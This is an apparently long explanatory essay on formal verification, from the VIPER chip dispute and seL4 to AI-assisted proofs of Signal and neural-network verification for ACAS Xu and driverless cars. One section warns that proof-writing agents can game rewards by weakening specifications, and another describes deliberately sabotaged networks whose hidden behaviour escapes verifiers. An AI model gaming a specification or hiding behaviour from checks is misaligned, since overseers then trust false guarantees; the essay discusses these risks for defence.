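Cohn's more general point was that a proof compares two descriptions. Logic does not apply to the designers' intention, which is in their heads, or to the chip, which is a physical object. She found small errors in the top-level specification and the major state model that the manufactured chips did not have, which shows how loosely the models and the chips were connected. The manufacturers seem to have worked from different design documents, and they were already making the chips when her work on the major state level began. A fault in the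 chips could just as easily have been missing from her models.

She also made a mistake herself when translating a diagram of the block model into logic. She swapped the names of two lines, then derived plausible results from the wrong description. She noticed the error much later, while looking through the description unsystematically. The theorem prover had accepted every step because it could not check the description against the diagram.

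### From the brochure to the High Court

The trade press was enthusiastic from the start. *The Viper microprocessor* (Dettmer, 1986) described the design as a major advance in using mathematics to verify a logic design. The advertising went further. Cohn quotes one promotional text that claims a proof that the chip conforms to its specification, and another that claims the same for the gate-level design. She allowed that the first might just be loosely worded, but thought the second could be called false. She warned that the results could be catastrophic if people took such statements to mean that the design could not fail.

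RSRE scientist Clive Pygott had checked the gates with a simulation method called intelligent exhaustion. RSRE believed it would never accept a wrong circuit, but the method depended heavily on human care. So in August 1989 RSRE checked a newer version of the chip with a different tool, which confirmed everything except some comparators that had too many inputs for it to handle. This was serious engineering, but it was not the unbroken proof described in the advertisements. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor*, examined the gate-level claim and found too little evidence to support it.

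By then VIPER had a civilian customer, the Australian company Teknis, which was using it in an A$12 million control system for railway signals and crossings. A July 1990 *Computer Weekly* article, reproduced in full in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990), reported that Teknis was threatening legal action for misrepresentation. Teknis had been working with the chip for 18 months when it learned of the criticisms. Charter Technologies, the British firm licensed to sell the technology, claimed that nobody had shown it Cohn's May 1988 report until mid-1989. The ministry replied that the dispute was about the interpretation of words, that nothing is absolutely fail-safe, and that no VIPER chip was known to have failed.

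In 1991 Charter sued the ministry in the High Court, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested the case. Charter went out of business before the trial, so no judge ruled on what a seller must do before calling a design proved.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw in the affair a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". He later distinguished two meanings. A formal proof, as logicians understand it, is a chain of steps that each follow an explicit rule, so a machine can check it. A rigorous argument, as mathematicians understand it, only has to convince people who know the subject. Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, defended the looser meaning, arguing that most of mathematics would otherwise count as unproved.

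Thomas was right about mathematics, but that would not have helped Teknis, because a company choosing a chip for a level crossing needs to know which properties someone has checked, by what method and down to which level of the design. VIPER may well have been an excellent chip, but customers who trusted it because of the advertised proof were relying on evidence that did not exist. Their trust was unwarranted even if the trains ran safely. In *Proof and the computer*, MacKenzie (1996) put part of the blame on a commercial and regulatory environment that tempts specialists to claim certainty, and argued that they must resist that temptation.

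### The quarrel over program proofs

Computer scientists had been arguing about such claims for more than a decade. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which exposes mistakes. Proofs about programs, they said, are too long and dull for anyone to do this. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifying system a 300-line program and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer then knows that the program is formally correct, but not how dependable it is or what happens beyond the limits within which it works.

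Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of the field, called an early version of the paper a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. Leslie Lamport wrote that a theorem either follows from a set of axioms or does not, and that a general election cannot decide which. Software now checks proofs, which supports Lamport's view on that point. But it cannot establish whether a theorem is the one people wanted. As Cohn's swapped names show, people still need to read and discuss specifications in the way De Millo and colleagues described.

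Brian Cantwell Smith took up this second problem in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), which he wrote for a meeting on accidental nuclear war. The paper opens with an American radar station in Greenland that reported a massive Soviet missile attack in October 1960 after detecting the rising moon. Smith explained that every program acts through a model of the world, and that the model leaves most of the world out. A proof can compare the program with the model, but there is no similar theory of how the model relates to the world. A warning system could meet its specification and still start a war if the people who wrote the specification hadn't thought about the moon.

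The philosopher James Fetzer made the most sweeping claim in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), that no method can verify the behaviour of real machines with complete reliability, even in theory. He distinguished a program as a set of abstract instructions from a program as something that makes a physical machine behave in a certain way. He argued that people can prove theorems about the instructions, but what the machine does depends on cause and effect, which they can learn about only through observation, and never with certainty.

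Ten verification researchers replied in a joint letter that called Fetzer's article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. They objected that he had attacked a claim specialists did not make, since all applied mathematics describes the world through models. Engineers still calculate the load on a bridge, even though the calculation relies on a model. Cohn's report of May 1988 supports the specialists on this point, because it stated the same limit on her own proof months before Fetzer's article appeared. John Dobson and Brian Randell took a middle position in a reply whose title contrasted the "public image" of program verification with its "private reality". There was the same contrast with VIPER, since Cohn described her proof modestly while the advertisements presented it as much stronger.

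Fetzer's argument is correct, but it refutes only the claim that a proof gives certainty about a machine. It doesn't refute the comparative claim, because tests can't give certainty either. It does show that a proof is not enough without evidence that the machine behaves as the proof describes.

### A proof that reaches the code

An operating-system kernel controls a computer's memory and decides what each program may use. If it has a flaw, an attacker who gets into one program may be able to take over the whole machine. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, working in Australia, published a proof of the seL4 kernel in 2009. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines for each line of code.

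The main theorem is one of *functional correctness*, which means that the C code can do only what the specification allows. This rules out classes of common faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Testing and early use had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the proof of it began, and the proof revealed another 144.

Functional correctness alone does not make a kernel secure, because the specification might allow something harmful. The team therefore also proved that, under the specification, a program cannot change data it has no permission to change, and cannot learn data it has no permission to read, though only under conditions on how the system is set up. They then proved that the compiled machine code matched the C code on one family of processors, so nobody had to trust the compiler there.

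In 2009 Klein and colleagues stated that their proof assumed that the compiler worked, that about 600 lines of low-level assembly code were correct, that the kernel had started up properly, and that the processor and its memory behaved as described. A buyer could read these assumptions next to the theorem, whereas VIPER's customers had no comparable list in their brochures. Researchers could also work on removing the assumptions, and the one about the compiler was among those they later removed.

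### A helicopter under attack

The American defence research agency DARPA tried out this kind of software between 2012 and 2017 in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). It had one set of teams build secure vehicles and a separate team of professional attackers try to break into them.

The work began with a small quadcopter, which the attackers took over easily. The builders then rewrote its software in programming languages that rule out memory errors, and checked that it ignored any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender. The attackers had six weeks with the new version and all its source code, and found no way in.

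Boeing's Little Bird, an uncrewed version of a full-sized helicopter, was a harder case because it carried a lot of existing software that nobody was going to rewrite or verify. The engineers put seL4 on its mission computer and ran the unverified programs in separate compartments. They then gave the attackers full control of the camera software in one compartment, which a real intruder would first have had to gain. The attackers could crash that compartment but could not get out of it or disturb the flight. In February 2017 the helicopter flew over the hills near Mesa, Arizona, while rogue camera software and a virus from a memory stick attacked the mission computer. Some subsystems were compromised, but the safety pilot on board never had to touch the controls.

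The kernel's proof concerned only which parts of memory each program could reach. Nobody had proved that the helicopter would fly safely or that its camera software was sound. The engineers designed the helicopter so that the limits on memory access were what mattered, and they therefore did not need to trust the camera software. Software layers around AI agents rely on the same idea.

The trial also gave evidence that no proof can, because the attackers could attack the proof's assumptions. But it lasted only six weeks, and by Littlewood and Strigini's rule, six weeks without a break-in would on its own justify only even odds of another six. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from the proof, with the trial as a check that the real helicopter matched the model in the ways the attackers thought to try. Together, the proof and the trial justified trusting seL4 to keep the camera's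 software away from the flight controls, but not to keep a secret from a program that can measure time.

### Faults outside the proof

A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. A program can often work out what another program has been doing by timing its own memory reads. The proof that seL4 protects secrets does not cover this, because its model leaves out how long memory reads take. David Cock and colleagues measured such leaks in seL4 on several processors in 2014.

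In January 2018 researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, two families of attack on the processors in most of the world's computers. To save time, these processors start work on instructions before it is clear whether they will be needed. If they are not needed, the processor discards the results, but traces stay in the cache, and a program can use them to read data it has no permission to read. The seL4 proof contained no errors, but it assumed that the processor behaved as described, and the description omitted this behaviour.

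Memory chips can break the assumptions too. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. For a helicopter this could be worse than a timing leak, because it changes data instead of revealing it. Better proofs about the kernel would not help with either fault. Engineers have to choose hardware that resists such attacks, or add the behaviour to the model and prove the property again.

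In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked for failures closer to the verified code. A distributed system is a program that runs on several computers and has to keep working when some of them fail. Fonseca's team reviewed and tested three that came with proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs lay | Number |
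|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Tools that carried out the verification | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Some of the bugs could crash servers or give users wrong answers. A verified program can fail while its theorems remain true if, say, the proof assumes that messages always arrive whole but the connecting code sometimes passes on half a message. Most of the 16 bugs came from assumptions about a small part of the unproved code, so testers knew where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit for that code that could find 13 of the bugs automatically. This supports Rushby's advice to test verified software thoroughly, and it suggests testing it mainly where it meets unproved code.

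The zero in the table supports the comparative claim, and compilers provide stronger evidence. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on randomly generated programs, and every ordinary compiler they tried sometimes produced wrong machine code without warning. After about six years of processor time, they found no such errors in the latest version of CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof. The errors they had found earlier in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover.

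A proof can also be less complete than its publishers think. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptographic library. Two were in the mathematical specification and one was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with the library's makers at the time, so the finding needs independent confirmation. If confirmed, it would be a smaller example of the problem with VIPER.

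### When proofs become cheap

At seL4's rate, few organisations could afford to verify anything much larger than a kernel. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would change this, because language models are well suited to writing proofs and a proof checker will catch their mistakes. He also argued that AI increases the need for proofs, and said he would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

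Results from 2026 support him on speed. Lean FRO (2026) describes an experiment in which AI-assisted work on a proof in the language Lean took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced a new proof of a widely used cryptographic library. The original proof had taken three people five months. The system writes the internal specifications and proofs itself, but people supply the top-level statement of what the library should do.

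Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem worked on a larger scale. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the model Claude turned existing tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions. The work exposed hundreds of hidden errors. One, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why ordinary tests missed it. The guarantees apply to programs that do one thing at a time in a simulated Linux environment, and Anthropic stressed that verified software is not free of errors.

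Google DeepMind worked on the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. Each message gets a new key, and nobody can work out old keys from later ones, so a thief who steals today's key cannot read last week's messages. The two phones also keep exchanging new secrets, so the thief eventually loses the ability to read new messages. A thief who still has access to one of the phones can keep reading, because they see the new secrets too.

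DeepMind's researchers wanted to prove such properties for the code that a processor executes, not just for the design, so they worked on the compiled form of libsignal, the library that implements the protocol. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the steps. AI agents based on the model Gemini 4 Carbon first used Lean to describe the processor's instructions, its memory and how Linux runs a program. People and agents then wrote specifications for Signal's cryptography, followed by about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines connected that reasoning to the individual machine instructions.

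According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification, and the agents marked about 1% of the codebase for people to look at again. When the researchers put two old bugs back into a separate copy of Signal, the system proved in both cases that the altered version was insecure, rather than just failing to prove it secure.

DeepMind compares the project's four weeks with the years that expert teams have needed for such tasks. This makes the AI look somewhat better than it should, because the project built on earlier proofs. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes some of these, which covered only the core of one new part of Signal. Signal Shot, a public project run by Signal, Lean FRO and Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation, aims to verify the whole application. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente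 la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Google declined to say what the four weeks cost. Proofs clearly take less time now, but how much cheaper they are is less clear.

The trusted base is smaller than the proof but still substantial. Libnanews' *Signal* puts it at about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description, plus assumptions that the basic cryptographic functions, whose code the proof does not cover, are secure. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* adds that the result covers conversations between two people but not groups. The exchange that opens a conversation should keep messages secret even from a future quantum computer, but its identity check still relies on an older assumption that such a computer could break.

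Some of the coverage was less careful. Tom's Hardware wrote that the result means "Signal is safe", though the same article explains that the proof would probably miss code added to the app to copy people's messages. The proof is a good reason to trust one version of libsignal to protect conversations between two people, on a phone to which no intruder has lasting access. It doesn't cover group chats, so someone who trusts one because of the proof is in the same position as the customers who believed the VIPER brochure.

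### Choosing what to prove

DeepMind's researchers reported that most of their effort went into specifications, and that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". ARIA's turn to cybersecurity avoids some of this difficulty, but the goal can still be hard to state. Cryptographers who analysed how Signal changes its keys, including what happens when messages arrive out of order, found three attacks. Signal's developers fixed all three. One attack exploited a flaw in the protocol's specification, so a valid proof that the code followed the specification would not have prevented it.

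AI can help write specifications, and Anthropic's libraries show how far this can go when the requirement is much the same for every program. Nobody wants a library to crash, so people can settle that requirement once and let the AI apply it hundreds of times. For privacy, people have more to decide, including whether the attacker holds the phone for an hour or for good, whether the server is hostile, and whether it matters that an observer can see who is talking to whom. Different users could reasonably want different answers.

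Even arithmetic needs such decisions. MacKenzie's *Negotiating Arithmetic, Constructing Proof* describes how designers proposed several systems of computer arithmetic and had to negotiate a standard, because mathematics alone did not determine which to use. A prover can show that a chip follows the standard only after people have agreed on it.

Another reason not to give AI the final say is that an agent rewarded for finished proofs can earn the reward by making the specification easier to meet. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) warns that agents can produce convincing evidence for incorrect software as easily as verified software. The system it describes therefore protects the specifications from the agents and accepts no solver's answer without a certificate. The DeepMind researcher Swarat Chaudhuri, quoted in Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, similarly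 rejects an arrangement in which AI sets the goals, writes the proofs and in effect sits exams it has written for itself.

A second AI could review the first one's specification and would probably catch many mistakes. But its approval would be another opinion about what people want, with no formal statement of their wishes to check it against. Someone has to read the specification and decide whether it matches what people want, much as De Millo and colleagues said of proofs in 1979. For Signal, that means reading 26,000 lines. At 100 lines an hour, one careful reader would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, which is longer than the whole project took.

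## Neural networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions

Programmers wrote seL4 and Signal as code, so a proof can cover each instruction. A neural network's behaviour instead depends on thousands or billions of numbers. Training adjusts them until the network's answers are good enough, and nobody can say what most of those numbers do individually. Verifying a limit on the network's behaviour requires either proving something about the numbers themselves or surrounding the network with a component that can be verified.

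ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions, is a favourite test case for the direct approach. Its designers worked out the best response to a vast number of situations and stored the answers in a table. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, a lot for a certified aircraft computer, so researchers trained neural networks that imitate it and need less than three megabytes. The networks were an early research prototype, so their flaws are not evidence about any system now flying.

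### Seven inputs and five pieces of advice

Engineers call the aircraft that carries the system the *ownship* and the other aircraft the *intruder*. The system uses seven facts about them.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | Any angle |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | Any angle |
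| Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation | Nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds |
| Previous advice | Five values |

The advice is either "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one by 3.

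The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the last two inputs. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores every piece of advice, and the system follows the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden nodes in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

### How Reluplex works

Engineers had already tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that could prove properties of the networks for every input in a range. Earlier tools had handled networks with at most about 20 hidden nodes.

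Each hidden node multiplies each number it receives by a parameter and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the node passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero. A node is therefore either on or off. Once the state of every node is known, the network reduces to linear equations, which a standard method called simplex solves quickly. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so no program could try them all.

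Reluplex avoids most of this work by guessing a solution and repairing it. Katz and colleagues demonstrate the method on a tiny network with one input, x, and two hidden nodes. One node receives x and the other receives −x, and the network's output is the sum of theirs. They ask whether any input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1.

1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero. The output is too low, so it raises the output to 0.5.
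2. The nodes must now add up to 0.5, so it makes the first node pass on 0.5.
3. That node still receives 0, so its two values don't match. Reluplex raises the value it receives to 0.5.
4. The first node receives x, so x must be 0.5. The second node then receives −0.5 and correctly passes on zero.

The value x = 0.5 now satisfies every condition, so it is a solution. To prove a safety property, Reluplex searches in the same way for an input that violates it. If no such input exists, the property holds.

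Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that the same network's output never exceeds 1. Each node passes on at most 1, so adding the two maximums gives a limit of 2, which is too weak. The solver can then cover all of the infinitely many inputs by checking two cases, one with the first node on and one with it off. If the first node is on, x is positive, so the second node is off and the output is x, which is at most 1. If the first node is off, the output comes entirely from the second node and is again at most 1.

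Reluplex splits on a node only after several repairs have failed. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the nodes often determined the state of all the others.

### What held and what failed

One of the ten properties is that the system always advises a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, so "clear of conflict" must never get the lowest score. It covers every situation in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, the aircraft are flying almost exactly towards each other, the ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960. Reluplex searched 42 of the networks for an exception and proved that none had one, which took about eight hours in total.

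| Property | Networks checked | Held | Counterexample | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores below a set limit when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" never gets the worst score in similar situations | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| The system advises a turn when the intruder is close ahead and approaching | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| The system advises a turn when the intruder is close ahead and moving away more slowly than the ownship | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
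| Four properties that each specify the right advice in one region | 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The system never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After a weak left turn, with large vertical separation, the system advises the same turn or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 35 counterexamples in the second row came from a problem with the property. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away, and Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable. The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

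Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to the inputs could change the advice. They proved that, around one situation, changing each input by up to 0.025 would not alter the advice, but they found a change of at most 0.05 that did. They could prove such stability across all situations at once only for smaller networks.

### When the aircraft starts to move

Each of these proofs covers a single piece of advice, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a long series of them, because each turn changes the positions that the network receives a second later. A *closed-loop* analysis includes both the network and the motion of the aircraft.

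Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried out such an analysis under favourable assumptions. The sensors were perfect, both aircraft kept a constant speed, the intruder flew straight, and the ownship followed all advice immediately and exactly. Real aircraft are less predictable, so a proof of safety under these assumptions would have limited value. A collision would still be strong evidence of a fault, because a bad sensor or a slow response could not have caused it.

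Bak and Tran worked backwards from near-collisions, which they defined as two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. They divided all the ways this could happen into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept only the positions where the network would have given the advice that led to the near-collision. They then repeated the calculation, going back one second at a time. If no earlier positions remained, the aircraft could not have reached that group. If the calculation got back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, it had found a complete encounter ending in a near-collision. Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the network to keep the number of cases finite.

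The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. To check whether rounding had caused these near-collisions, Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks and no rounding, and the aircraft still came too close.

In one encounter, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear. In a second, more worrying encounter, the intruder was approaching from behind and the ownship was already moving away from its path, but the system turned the ownship back into it. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment, the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different numbers as inputs to the network.

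The earlier proofs did not exclude such encounters because none of the ten properties concerned how far apart the aircraft would end up. One proved property covers an intruder straight ahead, at most 1,800 feet away and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so the aircraft meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the advised aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. The network gives the advice that the property requires, and the aircraft still nearly collide. Katz and colleagues did not claim to have proved that the advice avoids collisions, and suggested checking this by combining their method with earlier work on safe regions.

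Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for ownships flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof covers an aircraft only if it rounds its inputs in the same way as the system they analysed. They also checked for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft approaching each other at 2,200 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. They note that known methods could extend the analysis to cover the time in between.

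Their comparison with simulation is good evidence that proof gives more assurance than testing. They simulated 150 million random encounters in which the height difference between the aircraft stayed at zero, and found about 1,700 near-collisions, none with an ownship faster than 452 feet per second. The backward search found a near-collision with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second. Simulation found about seven near-collisions in another 150 million encounters in which the aircraft were also approaching each other vertically.

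Averaging simulation results can also hide this kind of fault. Engineers often judge a collision-avoidance system by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without it. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

### The arithmetic on the aircraft

Even a complete closed-loop proof might describe a slightly different network from the one on board. Mathematicians usually treat the values in a network as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. For example, a calculator that keeps only three significant digits would work out 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 as 0, because it would round 1,004 to 1,000 before subtracting. If it subtracted first, it would get 4. Real computers keep many more digits, but the order in which they add numbers still affects the result, and on a graphics processor that order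 may change from one run to the next.

A verifier can make rounding errors of its own. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic was much slower. Katz and colleagues had it measure the accumulated error and correct its equations when the error grew too large, but acknowledged that this "does not guarantee soundness".

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that fixing the verifier's own arithmetic would not be enough, because a verifier can be right about a network computed with exact arithmetic but still be wrong about the network as it runs. They built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on how the computer performs its sums. One, which recognised handwritten digits, was right 98.11% of the time on some computer set-ups and 0.11% on others. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour in some of the networks.

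These networks had been deliberately sabotaged. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the scores very little, so it should affect the advice mainly when two scores are almost equal. But that argument requires trusting whoever trained the network, so they become part of the trusted base.

Szász and colleagues suggest that a verifier could give a sound result for a computer that always does its arithmetic in the same known order, if the verifier uses that order and the same rounding rules. A closed-loop method like Bak and Tran's may avoid part of the problem, because it runs the network on a finite set of inputs instead of reasoning about its equations. The results still apply only if the aircraft's computer gives the same answers as the one used for the analysis.

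The organisers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, have also had to deal with rounding. They used to accept counterexamples that broke a property's conditions by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a counterexample must now satisfy the original conditions exactly on a fixed reference system before it can overturn another tool's proof. In borderline cases, the result can still depend on the software that runs the network.

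### How large a network can be

Reluplex's times are now out of date. Its checks of the property in the first row of the results took more than four and a half days in total. The 2026 competition still included the ACAS Xu networks, but gave tools an average of about two minutes for each question. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on what each layer can output and splits the problem when those limits are too loose, as in the small example above. It does much of this work on graphics processors.

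| 2026 benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a flight controller | Steers a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 |
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | Classify images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifies images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifies images | 138 million | 150,528 |

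These figures show what the organisers asked the tools to verify, and the tools did not necessarily succeed. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard a question about it is to answer. Some questions about VGGNet16 let only one pixel change, which makes them far easier to answer than if all 150,528 inputs could change at once. The flight controller is the smallest network in the table, but the property to be verified concerns how the quadrotor moves over time.

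*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes benchmarks in which most properties require that a small change to an input not change the answer much. Others require a larger input to give a larger output, or a predicted power flow to stay within a power line's limits. A format introduced in 2026 also allows properties that compare two networks or several runs of one network.

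Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are particularly hard to verify. To keep verification manageable, that benchmark used vision transformers with only two or three layers, which classified only about 60% of images correctly. The verification questions allowed each colour value to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

Neither competition included a general-purpose language model. The nearest benchmark was the sentence classifier with 4,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions. More computing power would help with verifying larger models, but someone would still have to specify what to prove. A proof that small changes of wording never alter a chatbot's answer would be of little use if the original answer was dangerous.

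AI is now helping to write verifiers. Two researchers used Claude Code to build vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, in two months. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns only 10 for a correct one, so developers have good reason to be careful. But a high score is only test evidence that a verifier is sound, so a verifier that produces no certificate remains in the trusted base.

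### Verifying a monitor instead

Engineers can avoid the problem of size by verifying a small monitor and a simple backup instead of the network. The monitor checks the positions of the aircraft and hands control to the backup when a collision becomes possible. The proof holds whatever the network advises. The British programme's gatekeeper uses the same approach.

A head-on encounter shows how such a monitor could work. Suppose both aircraft fly at 1,000 feet per second at the same height, and the backup always makes a strong turn. The ownship needs about 4.4 seconds to move 500 feet sideways, and in that time the aircraft get about 8,800 feet closer. If the monitor checks once a second, the aircraft may get another 2,000 feet closer between checks. If the distance reading may also be wrong by 500 feet, the monitor must order the turn when the reading falls to about 11,300 feet.

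The right distance depends on the encounter. If the ownship flies at only 100 feet per second and the intruder at 1,200, the turn alone needs about 18,000 feet. The monitor therefore must sense the distance and direction of the intruder, the speed and heading of both aircraft, and the difference in height. It also needs a reliable numerical limit on the error and delay in each measurement, because a proof depends on those limits, even though a network can learn to cope with noisy readings without them.

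The monitor cannot determine from sensor data what the intruder will do next. Bak and Tran point out that no system can guarantee safety against a faster aircraft that is trying to cause a collision, so the proof must assume some limit on how the intruder manoeuvres. Allowing for a wider range of manoeuvres makes the monitor take over more often, and operators may then switch it off, as happened with the altitude warning in Guam. In other traffic, the backup may also turn the aircraft away from one intruder and towards another.

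If the monitor can sense all this, a proof about it gives better grounds for trust than the proofs about the network did, because the monitor's specification concerns the distance between the aircraft. The most serious remaining risk is an intruder that the sensors miss. If the monitor and the network share sensors, neither will react to it. Littlewood and Rushby's formula for two-channel systems has a separate term for such common causes of failure. A second, independent sensor might reduce that term, but a better proof about the monitor would not.

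## A proved safe following distance for driverless cars

A monitor can guarantee that two aircraft stay apart only if it assumes some limit on how the other aircraft manoeuvres. A driverless car needs a similar assumption about every vehicle around it, and people drive most of them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of such assumptions in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* and proved what follows from them. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and named their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

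### Never the cause of a crash

RSS does not promise that a car will never crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides, can't stop one of them from driving into it. The only way to avoid ever being in that position is not to drive. The promise is instead that a car following the rules will never *cause* a collision, and there are five rules:

1. Do not hit another car from behind.
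2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you right of way, and don't take it by force.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

The law already expects drivers to take "reasonable care", and RSS is an attempt to turn that phrase into mathematics.

In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a driverless Waymo taxi, fell onto the road and died after another car hit them, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Under the first rule, the rider would normally be responsible for the initial collision, so a car could obey RSS perfectly and still be in that crash without causing it. The proof would rule out all collisions only if every road user followed the rules and nobody braked harder than the model allows.

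### The formula, term by term

The simplest part of RSS concerns two cars in one lane, going the same way. The rear car must leave enough room to stop if the front car brakes as hard as it can. In the worst case the rear car is accelerating at that moment, and goes on accelerating until it reacts. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The most it can accelerate during that time is a. The rear car can always brake at b_min or more, and the front car never brakes harder than b_max.

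Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Distance the rear car covers at its present speed before reacting | 10 m |
| ½ a ρ² | Extra distance because it is accelerating | 0.25 m |
| (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) | Its braking distance, now from 21 m/s | 55.1 m |
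| − v_f² / (2 b_max) | The front car's braking distance, which gives the rear car more room | −25 m |
| d | Smallest safe gap | 40.4 m |

The front car brakes harder than the rear one, so once their speeds are equal, the gap shrinks until both have stopped. If a gap remains at that point, the cars did not collide while braking.

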